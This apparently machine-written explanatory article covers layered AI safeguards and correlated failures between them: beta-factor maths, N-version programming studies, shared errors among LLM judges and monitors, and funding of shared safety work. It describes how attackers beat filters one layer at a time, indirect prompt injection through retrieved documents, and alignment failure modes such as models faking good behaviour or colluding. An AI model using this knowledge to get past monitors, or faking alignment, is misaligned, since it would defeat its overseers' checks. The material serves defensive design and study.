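# Layered safeguards for AI systems and the funding of shared safety work

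## Layered safeguards and shared safety goods: the basic ideas

In AI safety, a safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. A filter that blocks requests for weapon designs is a safeguard, and so is a rule that a committee must approve each release. A safeguard that works alongside others is also called a layer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, combine many layers because no single one is reliable enough. This strategy, called defence in depth, is meant to ensure that the failure of one layer does not by itself lead to harm. The risk that remains with all the layers in place is the residual risk. It is never zero, so developers and regulators have to judge whether it is small enough. A developer can argue that the risk is small enough by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported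 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot with four layers of safeguards. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, one filter checks what users type, another checks what the model answers, and a monitor watches the content. A harmful answer has to get past all four. Developers stack safeguards because each technique has its own limits, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

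Some of the work behind these layers is useful to every developer. For example, a published study of how attackers fool filters helps anyone who runs a filter. Safety work is a shared safety good when it benefits many developers or the public, regardless of who pays for it. How to fund such work is a separate question from how to engineer the safeguards.

### From reactors to Swiss cheese

Nuclear engineers worked out defence in depth over several decades. They began with physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the fuel matrix, the cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment. Barriers alone were not enough, because they need protection themselves, and a reactor that loses its cooling can breach several in turn. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which an advisory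 group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels of equipment and procedure that keep the barriers whole or limit the damage if they fail:

1. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control systems and inspections catch deviations early.
3. Engineered safety systems control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Plant staff manage severe accidents that go beyond the plan.
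5. Emergency services off the site protect the public after a release.

Early versions of defence in depth had only three levels. Engineers learned from the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island how much safety depends on operators and on learning from earlier faults. The 1986 Chernobyl accident drew attention to off-site planning, weak regulators and poor safety culture. Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, dates the first description of the five levels to 1988. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses them as its framework.

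Two of the nuclear rules matter a good deal for AI. One is that having several layers does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing. The other is that the layers should be independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. In a common-cause failure, one condition makes several layers fail together, as when a fire both starts an accident and destroys the equipment for dealing with it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies this second rule to AI, recommending that layers draw on partly independent observations, models and authority so that one corrupted component cannot defeat them all.

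The best-known picture of this idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this with a "unitary model" of AI safety, the search for one extremely dependable technique, and rejects that model because no known technique guarantees enough safety.

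When applied to AI, the picture leaves out people who deliberately look for the holes. Nuclear layers exist mainly to compensate for broken components and human error. Bengio and colleagues note that AI filters and monitors prevent many unintentional harms but do worse against attacks optimised to defeat them. One crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. An attacker who has found a way through one layer can keep using it while searching for a hole in the next.

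### Why safety belongs to the whole system

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is the model together with what surrounds it, such as the chat window, the filters and the tools the model can use. The distinction matters because the same output can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made this case with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant harmful software. A phishing email is an ordinary email that may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the attacker never has to show the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any email, including marketing.

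In general, whether an output does harm depends on facts about its use, and a person with bad intentions can leave those facts out of the request. The model then can't tell harmful requests from innocent ones, so it must either refuse a whole class of innocent requests or let some harmful ones through. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to disinformation too. They cite research in which true but misleading posts did 50 times more than false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy, so a model that never wrote a falsehood could still supply material for disinformation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two separate conversations, one asking how to reach the ignition switch of an old car and the other asking which wires must touch to start it, neither of which looks like theft.

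Context matters in at least three ways. The first is who asks, since an account of the weak points in a country's plans for responding to a biological attack is as useful to a terrorist as to a health official. The second is what tools the model has. A command to delete files is only text in a chat window, but an AI agent with the right tools can run it. The third is who assesses the request. An analyst reviewing an account after the fact may have hundreds of its queries, and perhaps a real attack as evidence of intent, while a model deciding whether to answer may see only one request. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect after-the-fact detection to be far easier than building the right refusal into the model.

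They did not claim that the rule holds everywhere. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. At first they also made an exception for intimate images made without consent, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. Many developers refuse all nudes anyway because they lose little by doing so, whereas they would lose a great deal by refusing all email. A refusal inside the model therefore makes sense where the developer can accept losing the whole class of requests.

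Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong at the model level and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that training models to refuse is not useless.

Biology has since become a harder case for their view. In 2024 they argued that information on pathogens was already on the internet and that the difficult steps were in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, but the possible harm is so large that it may be worth losing some legitimate biology to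 keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Filtering training data also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

Safeguards inside the model also stay with its weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. If someone steals the weights, these safeguards still apply, but the filters and account checks on the developer's servers do not. This is only a partial advantage, because the thief can remove the model's refusals by retraining it on harmful examples.

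### Who holds the layers, and who keeps them working

Technical layers sit in the model or in the software around it. They include filtering training data, training the model to resist known attacks, monitoring, and sandboxing, which confines an AI agent to an environment where it cannot, for instance, post to the internet. Organisational layers are procedures inside the company, such as vetting users, releasing a model to small groups first, or committing in advance to halt development if tests find a specified dangerous capability.

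Other layers lie outside the company. Firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, email providers can scan for phishing, and governments can stockpile vaccines. These resemble the fifth nuclear level, which protects the public after the plant has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the company, though they concede that this places a great burden on the rest of society. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well most of these outside measures work against harms from AI. They also expect defence in depth as a whole to do less about systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, than about accidents and misuse.

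Every layer depends on people. Someone has to build the filter, keep it current and obey it even when it gets in the way of a profitable launch. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety takes time or money. The IAEA group made it a prerequisite at all five levels rather than a sixth level, because a careless organisation weakens every level at once. The group also listed culture among the influences that are hard to express as a probability, so a calculation of plant safety can easily miss it.

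Incentives affect the same decisions. The safety tax is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. For example, a company that delays a release to run more tests loses time and may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Incentives can also affect what a company tries to find out. When a tester gets a model to produce something dangerous, the developer can train that behaviour away and avoid bad press. But if the developer builds the strongest possible hacking tool around its own model, it may discover a misuse it can't prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the developer is better off not looking, so they recommend outside testers.

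On paper, nuclear operators are not allowed to run a reactor with a level of protection missing. AI developers had no equivalent check in early 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before a release, a developer's own decision that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

Economists classify goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether outsiders can be excluded. A public good, such as street lighting, can be used by one party without leaving less for others, and no one can easily be excluded from it. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, can also be shared without being used up, but outsiders can be excluded. Free-riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it.

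Shared safety goods fall on both sides of the line:

| Shared safety good | Does use leave less for others? | Can outsiders be shut out? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | Not after publication | Public good |
| Open evaluation tools | Little, but test questions can wear out | Not after release | Public good, with wear |
| Government testing | Testers' time: yes. Findings: no | Only from unpublished findings | Findings are a public good if published, a club good if only some developers see them |
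| Incident databases | No | Only if the keeper restricts access | Public good if open, club good if closed |
| Threat-information sharing | No | Yes, deliberately | Club good |

Research becomes a public good only when its owner publishes it, so a new defence that a company keeps to itself is still a private asset. Even published work does not help everyone equally, because using it takes skilled staff, computing power and often access to an advanced model.

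Evaluation tools are tests that measure what a model can do or how easily it fails. If the questions get into training data, later models score well without being any safer or more capable, and the test becomes less useful to everyone. Keeping the questions secret protects against this, but it turns an open tool into a club good.

Government testing uses scarce expert time to produce findings that can be shared. While an institute's experts are testing one model, they cannot test another. Any number of developers can use the same findings, but who benefits depends on whether the experts publish them, send them to several developers or return them only to the company whose model they tested.

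Incident databases are hard to fill because the company that reports a failure takes the embarrassment, while every reader gains from the account. The nuclear industry relies on such accounts. For example, the IAEA group describes training programmes in which a plant's staff study recent significant events at other plants.

Threat information is knowledge about attackers and their methods. Members of a sharing scheme have good reason to exclude outsiders, who may include the attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is one channel for sharing among developers. But an industry group leaves out governments, which hold classified intelligence on threats that Bengio and colleagues say AI developers cannot see.

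A company's own layers of safeguards depend on these shared goods. To train a model against attacks, a developer needs examples of attacks that work, and these may come from a rival, a university or a government tester. Separately developed models can share weaknesses, so one company's warning may be useful to another that has not noticed the problem. Suppose a study of new attacks costs 10 million dollars and spares each of five developers a loss of 4 million. The study would save them 20 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would be 6 million worse off, so each does best to wait for another to fund it.

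Companies have some reason to contribute. In his foreword to the IAEA report, the agency's director general observed that a serious accident in one place affects how the public sees nuclear power everywhere, and AI developers may fear the same for their own industry. But much of the harm from an AI failure would fall on people other than the developer and its customers, so a developer that counts only its own losses will stop funding safety work when much more of it would still benefit others. Even a developer that buys every filter and monitor it wants may still depend on research, tests and warnings that no single company has reason to fund in full.

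## What several imperfect layers are worth in theory

A developer deciding whether to pay for another layer needs to know how much protection it would add. The usual estimate multiplies the layers' failure rates, and it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more when layers share a weakness.

### The product rule

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Suppose a developer runs three filters in a row and each misses 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first filter lets through 100, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1. The stack's miss rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

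This works only if the second filter misses 10% of the 100 requests that have already fooled the first one, just as it misses 10% of requests in general. For any three layers A, B and C, the probability that all of them miss is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

If the layers are independent, the conditions make no difference and a developer can multiply the ordinary miss rates. Otherwise, a developer who has tested each filter only on its own does not know the last two terms.

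Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the rule to an insurance company's chatbot, using invented but plausible numbers. The model refuses 60% of direct attempts to override its instructions, a filter on the user's input catches 70%, and a filter on the output catches 50%. The share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. Against an indirect attack, where the malicious instructions are in a document that the chatbot retrieves, the same three layers let through 42%, because the input filter doesn't check the document. Adding a second, "quarantined" model that reads the documents but has no permission to do anything reduces that to 4.2%. When a user asks for a file they have no right to see, the model and both filters let every request through, and only access control on the files stops it. The protection that several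 layers give therefore depends on which attacks each one can stop.

False alarms also accumulate, because any one layer can block a legitimate request. In the insurance example, the two filters together wrongly block 4.9% of ordinary traffic. Ten independent layers that each wrongly blocked 2% would together block about 18%.

A mediocre layer can still be worth adding. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a human researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If the assistant overlooks everything the human overlooks, they miss 20% and the assistant adds nothing, even though it still spots 70% on its own.

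### When layers fail together

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms, according to Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. If each mechanism had a 10% chance of failing in an accident, and the failures were independent, a given three would fail together in 1 accident out of 1,000. The failures at Goldsboro were not independent, because the same crash caused all three.

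Nuclear risk analysts have a simple way to allow for such events, called the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that disable every layer at once, and the remaining failures are independent. For n layers that each fail with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The term βp covers the common causes, and the other term covers the case where every layer happens to fail separately. With p at 10%, the results are:

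| Number of layers | Independent (β = 0) | β = 5% | β = 10% | β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.01% | 2.00% |

With three layers and a β of 10%, the stack fails about 1.07% of the time, more than ten times as often as the product rule predicts. Almost all of that comes from the common-cause term, which more layers cannot reduce. Adding a fourth layer lowers the failure rate only to 1.01%, while keeping three layers and halving β lowers it to 0.59%. The 10% for β is an example, not a measurement of any AI system. American nuclear risk assessments now mostly use more detailed models, which separate failures that disable two components from those that disable three or more.

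A developer that doesn't know how its layers are related can guarantee only that the stack misses no more often than its best layer, as Eslamimehr (2026) proves in *SAGE*. Ten filters might therefore catch no more than the best one alone. The developer can guarantee more if it can put a limit γ (gamma) on the probability of a shared failure and the layers are otherwise independent. The stack then misses at most γ plus (1 − γ) times the product of the layers' miss rates. This limit stays above γ however many layers the developer adds.

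The two formulas look alike but have different implications for improving layers one by one. If a developer halves the miss rate of all three filters, from 10% to 5%, the beta-factor model with β at 10% has the stack's miss rate falling from 1.07% to 0.51%, because common-cause failures are a fixed share of each layer's failures and shrink along with them. In Eslamimehr's model with γ at 1%, the limit only falls from 1.10% to 1.01%. The beta-factor model is closer to the truth when the improvement reaches the shared cause, and Eslamimehr's is closer when it doesn't. Darapaneni and colleagues mention input and output filters that cannot read Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. Training both filters on more English examples would lower their measured miss rates without fixing this shared weakness.

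Layers can also fail together without sharing any components, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and each of three filters misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each filter misses 55% of those. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the filters are independent within each group, about 1.7% of attacks get past all three, nearly all of them hard ones. That is 17 times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates. Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that difficulty alone can make layers fail together, and found that two AI judges missed the same 5.2% of dangerous actions, when multiplying their miss rates predicted 1.1%.

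Making layers less alike is the usual remedy. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For AI, Eslamimehr recommends layers from different vendors, with different training data and different kinds of input. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that the opposite arrangement, in which a single model writes, defends and tests software, produces defects that no stage is well placed to detect.

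### Repeated attempts

All these figures are for a single attempt, and an attacker can try again. If a stack misses 1 attempt in 1,000 and someone makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the stack misses 1.07%, the attacker has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in 65 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same request again may only produce the same refusal, which helps the defender. But an attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt can work on beating one layer at a time, as long as the tricks that beat each layer can be combined. With three layers that each miss 10%, this takes an average of 10 tries per layer, or 30 in all, while blind guessing takes an average of 1,000. Hiding which layer blocked a request can therefore slow an attacker even if the layers themselves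 don't improve.

Detecting failed attempts lowers an attacker's chance of success even if the filters stay the same. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and the developer notices 1% of failed attempts and closes the account each time. An attacker who would otherwise succeed eventually has about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If the developer notices 10% of failed attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. The formula is s / (s + (1 − s)d), where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that a failed attempt leads to removal.

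But an attacker who can go through ten accounts raises that 1% back to about 9.5%, so removing accounts protects only as well as the checks that stop people from returning.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

The formulas need some estimate of how much the layers have in common. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai looked for shared weaknesses among alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* they compare seven:

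- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, using principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which ideally learns what the supervisor meant and not the supervisor's mistakes.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
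- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress it.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own to pursue.

Dung and Mai worked out from how each technique works, without running experiments, whether it would be vulnerable to each of seven failure modes. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a real chance of failing. Human feedback, for example, depends on people recognising a good answer. Raters can't reliably reward the truth when a model makes a claim that none of them can check, so the technique is vulnerable to very high capabilities. It is not vulnerable to collusion between AI systems, because no AI does the rating.

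| Failure mode | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Unclear or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the safety tax | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
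| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate, Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Human feedback, representation engineering | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Narrow bad training causes broad bad behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification | None |
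| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification | None |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheap techniques that fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If the failures always coincide, that chance is still 10%, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

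They recommend more research on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which have the fewest weaknesses in their summary table. They suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop these approaches than companies afraid of falling behind, because both carry a high safety tax. But the case for iterated amplification is less secure than it looks. In the table they list it as resistant to deception and collusion, while in the text they write that the AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. If we go by the text, it has four weaknesses, twice as many as representation engineering. They also list sudden capability jumps as an open question for Scientist AI in the table, but as a weakness in the text.

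Another recommendation is to combine debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, and representation engineering covers most of the failure modes that debate does not. The only one left would be the failure of good behaviour to carry over, to which both are vulnerable. However, only one of the two techniques resists each of most failure modes on the list. If debate fails to expose a deceptive model, for example, representation engineering is not expected to expose it either.

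Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. It covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes, and they expect experiments to overturn some of their judgements. They acknowledge that it is inherently uncertain whether a technique will work in circumstances nobody has yet seen. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they consider promising because those work so differently. Some of the techniques may not combine at all. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour together, whereas companies today build most of the abilities first. The analysis is most useful as a list of shared weaknesses to test for. It cannot supply a value for β, because a yes or no for each technique doesn't show how often two of them would fail on the same occasion.

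### Objections from the study of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that safety devices always make a system safer. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies have so many hidden interactions, and so little slack, that serious accidents are bound to happen, and that each added device brings new interactions. In 1966, the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan partly melted after a metal plate that the builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. AI safeguards can also create new openings for attackers. The quarantined model in the insurance example has to pass its summaries to the model that holds the permissions. Darapaneni and colleagues note that if an attacker gets an instruction through that channel, only one layer of protection remains.

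Ee and colleagues instead see complexity as a reason to have layers, because a failure may begin in any part of a complex system and no single defence covers every part. Perrow could accept that and still ask whether a particular layer removes more failures than it adds. Designers can improve the balance by limiting what a layer can do. In Eslamimehr's architecture, a faulty classifier may block an answer or send it for review, but it cannot authorise an exceptional action such as disclosing a user's data outside the company. Such limits contain the damage but don't rule out surprises like the failure of the Fermi plate, a piece of metal that was only supposed to stay in place.

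Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic disagreement with the Swiss cheese picture. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, including its managers and regulators, rather than as a chain of broken barriers. Some accidents happen because components interact badly even though each works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for contact with the ground and shut off the engines. In other accidents, several barriers fail for the same underlying reason. At the Bhopal chemical plant in India in 1984, the refrigeration unit, the gas scrubber and the flare tower were all out of action on the night of the leak, after the plant had been cutting costs and letting its safety equipment run down. Multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent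 would have made this look almost impossible.

The beta-factor model can represent Bhopal if the analyst treats management as a common cause and can put a number on it, but it cannot represent the Mars lander, because no layer failed. The reply to Leveson is therefore only partial. A calculation about layers estimates the risk from failures that someone has already described, and it should never be treated as the total risk. Layers are still useful as tools of control if someone is responsible for how they work together. Eslamimehr proposes one signed document for each release that lists the tests, unresolved findings, access controls, monitoring, approvals, an expiry date and estimates of how often the layers fail together. Such a document would have caught some of what went wrong at Bhopal, where people knew equipment was missing, but it would help less with a combination that nobody had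 thought to test.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can make an organisation less safe. He made the case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and in later work on guards at nuclear sites. People who know that others are checking may check less carefully themselves. Managers who believe they have a margin of safety may run the system harder. Adding guards also adds insiders, any of whom might be a thief.

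The amount of complacency needed to cancel the benefit of a fourth layer depends on how independent the layers are. If they are fully independent, each layer's miss rate would have to rise from 10% to about 18% before four layers were as bad as three with a 10% miss rate. With a β of 10%, a rise to 10.7% is enough, because the fourth layer adds so little. Sagan's objection is therefore strongest where layers already share weaknesses.

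Organisations can resist complacency by testing each layer as though the others were missing, putting a named person in charge of it, and recording its misses even when a later layer catches them. They can also adopt the nuclear industry's rule against running a plant with a layer missing. With software filters, the risk of complacency lies with the staff who update them. But to reliably detect a slip as small as 0.7 percentage points, a tester would need nearly 30,000 harmful cases before the change and as many after it. A test that large is feasible for an automated filter but not for a team of human reviewers.

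## Controlled tests of combined safeguards

Long before chatbots had filters, software engineers hoped to build very reliable systems out of imperfect programs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two versions will rarely fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and the signals on Swedish railways both used pairs of separately written programs, so their safety depended a good deal on whether the mistakes really were unrelated.

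### The 1986 experiment and the dispute over it

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the task, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs. For each input, they compared a program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program and counted any difference as a failure.

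Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. A shared teacher could not explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved students from both universities.

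Some shared failures came from students making the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Other shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code, but those inputs required the same calculation from each program. This pattern is expected when some inputs are harder to handle than others.

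Voting still helped a great deal. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three using majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 1. In the beta-factor model, the gap between the last two rates corresponds to a β of roughly 5 or 6%.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming casual, the task too small and the testing too limited, and they argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

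In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, since different faults can also make programs fail together. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested whether programs fail independently. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

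The critics cannot easily explain away the NASA result. Their complaint about scale is stronger, because the 1986 programs were only a few hundred lines long and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions had not failed independently on this problem. They did not want anyone to trust N-version programming with lives based on a calculation that assumed independence, but they did not call the method useless.

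### The same test with AI programmers

AI makes extra versions of a program cheap to produce, which removes one of the old objections to N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, language models with tools for writing and running code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

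Of those 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. The others failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometric error, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

The table compares the three experiments. All figures are failures per million inputs, and the last column is calculated from each study's own results.

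| Experiment | Versions | Average single version | Average group of three | Group of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | about 700 | about 40 | about 1 |
| NASA-led study | 20 | about 6,000 | about 200 | not reported |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is worthwhile even though failures are correlated. However, their average overstates the benefit, because one bad program accounts for more than half of the failures. The other programs failed on about 173 inputs on average, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting the bad one. Voting does limit the worst case, since the worst group of three failed on 419 inputs and the worst single program on 10,469.

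In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming problems and twelve models, which reduced the risk that one unusual specification would skew the results. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and had the rest vote in groups of three or five. Voting among five raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. Failures were also more alike on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and a backup is most useful in those cases.

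Diversity did not always improve results, though. Groups of five from a single model were fully correct 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, probably because the strongest models supplied more of the single-model groups. A developer who replaces a good layer with a worse one to add variety can therefore reduce protection.

### When one model checks another

Developers often use one language model to grade or monitor another, and the check fails if both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In the other, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random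 choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of questions whatever their errors look like. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of similarity:

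κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, κ rose with capability, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

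Some of the agreement may come from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines questions that all or nearly all of 37 models got wrong, and traces some of the agreement to flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong, models that give the right answer appear to share an error. Comparing models with random guessing can also exaggerate their similarity, since exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. The figures therefore probably overstate how much the models have in common, but neither problem easily explains why models from the same company are more alike.

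Suppose a model and its checker each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the system raises an alarm when they disagree. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong answers at random, they give the same wrong answer on 1.3% of questions, and no alarm sounds. If the checker instead fails on half the questions that the model gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the share of questions with an undetected error rises to 6%, even though the checker is still 80% accurate overall.

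Both studies found this weakness in models used as judges. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Judges often overrated models from their own company the most. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

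Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one, and found that the stronger model improved more when the two made different mistakes. They point out that this is a correlation. To show that similarity reduces the improvement, researchers would need a reliable way to make one model less similar to another without making it worse, and nobody has one.

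Exam questions are also an imperfect stand-in for safety monitoring. Recognising a dangerous action may be easier than planning one, and a monitor can use information that the model doesn't have, such as the account's history. But Yang's two AI judges also tended to miss the same dangerous actions, so shared errors aren't confined to exams. A developer choosing a monitor should test it on mistakes made by the developer's own model, with people supplying the correct answers. Buying the monitor from another company helps, but the developer still needs to run that test.

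### Filtering the training data, then adding circuit-breaking

Two layers of different kinds should have less in common than two language models do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested such a pair on models whose weights anyone can download. Filters on the developer's servers don't cover downloaded copies.

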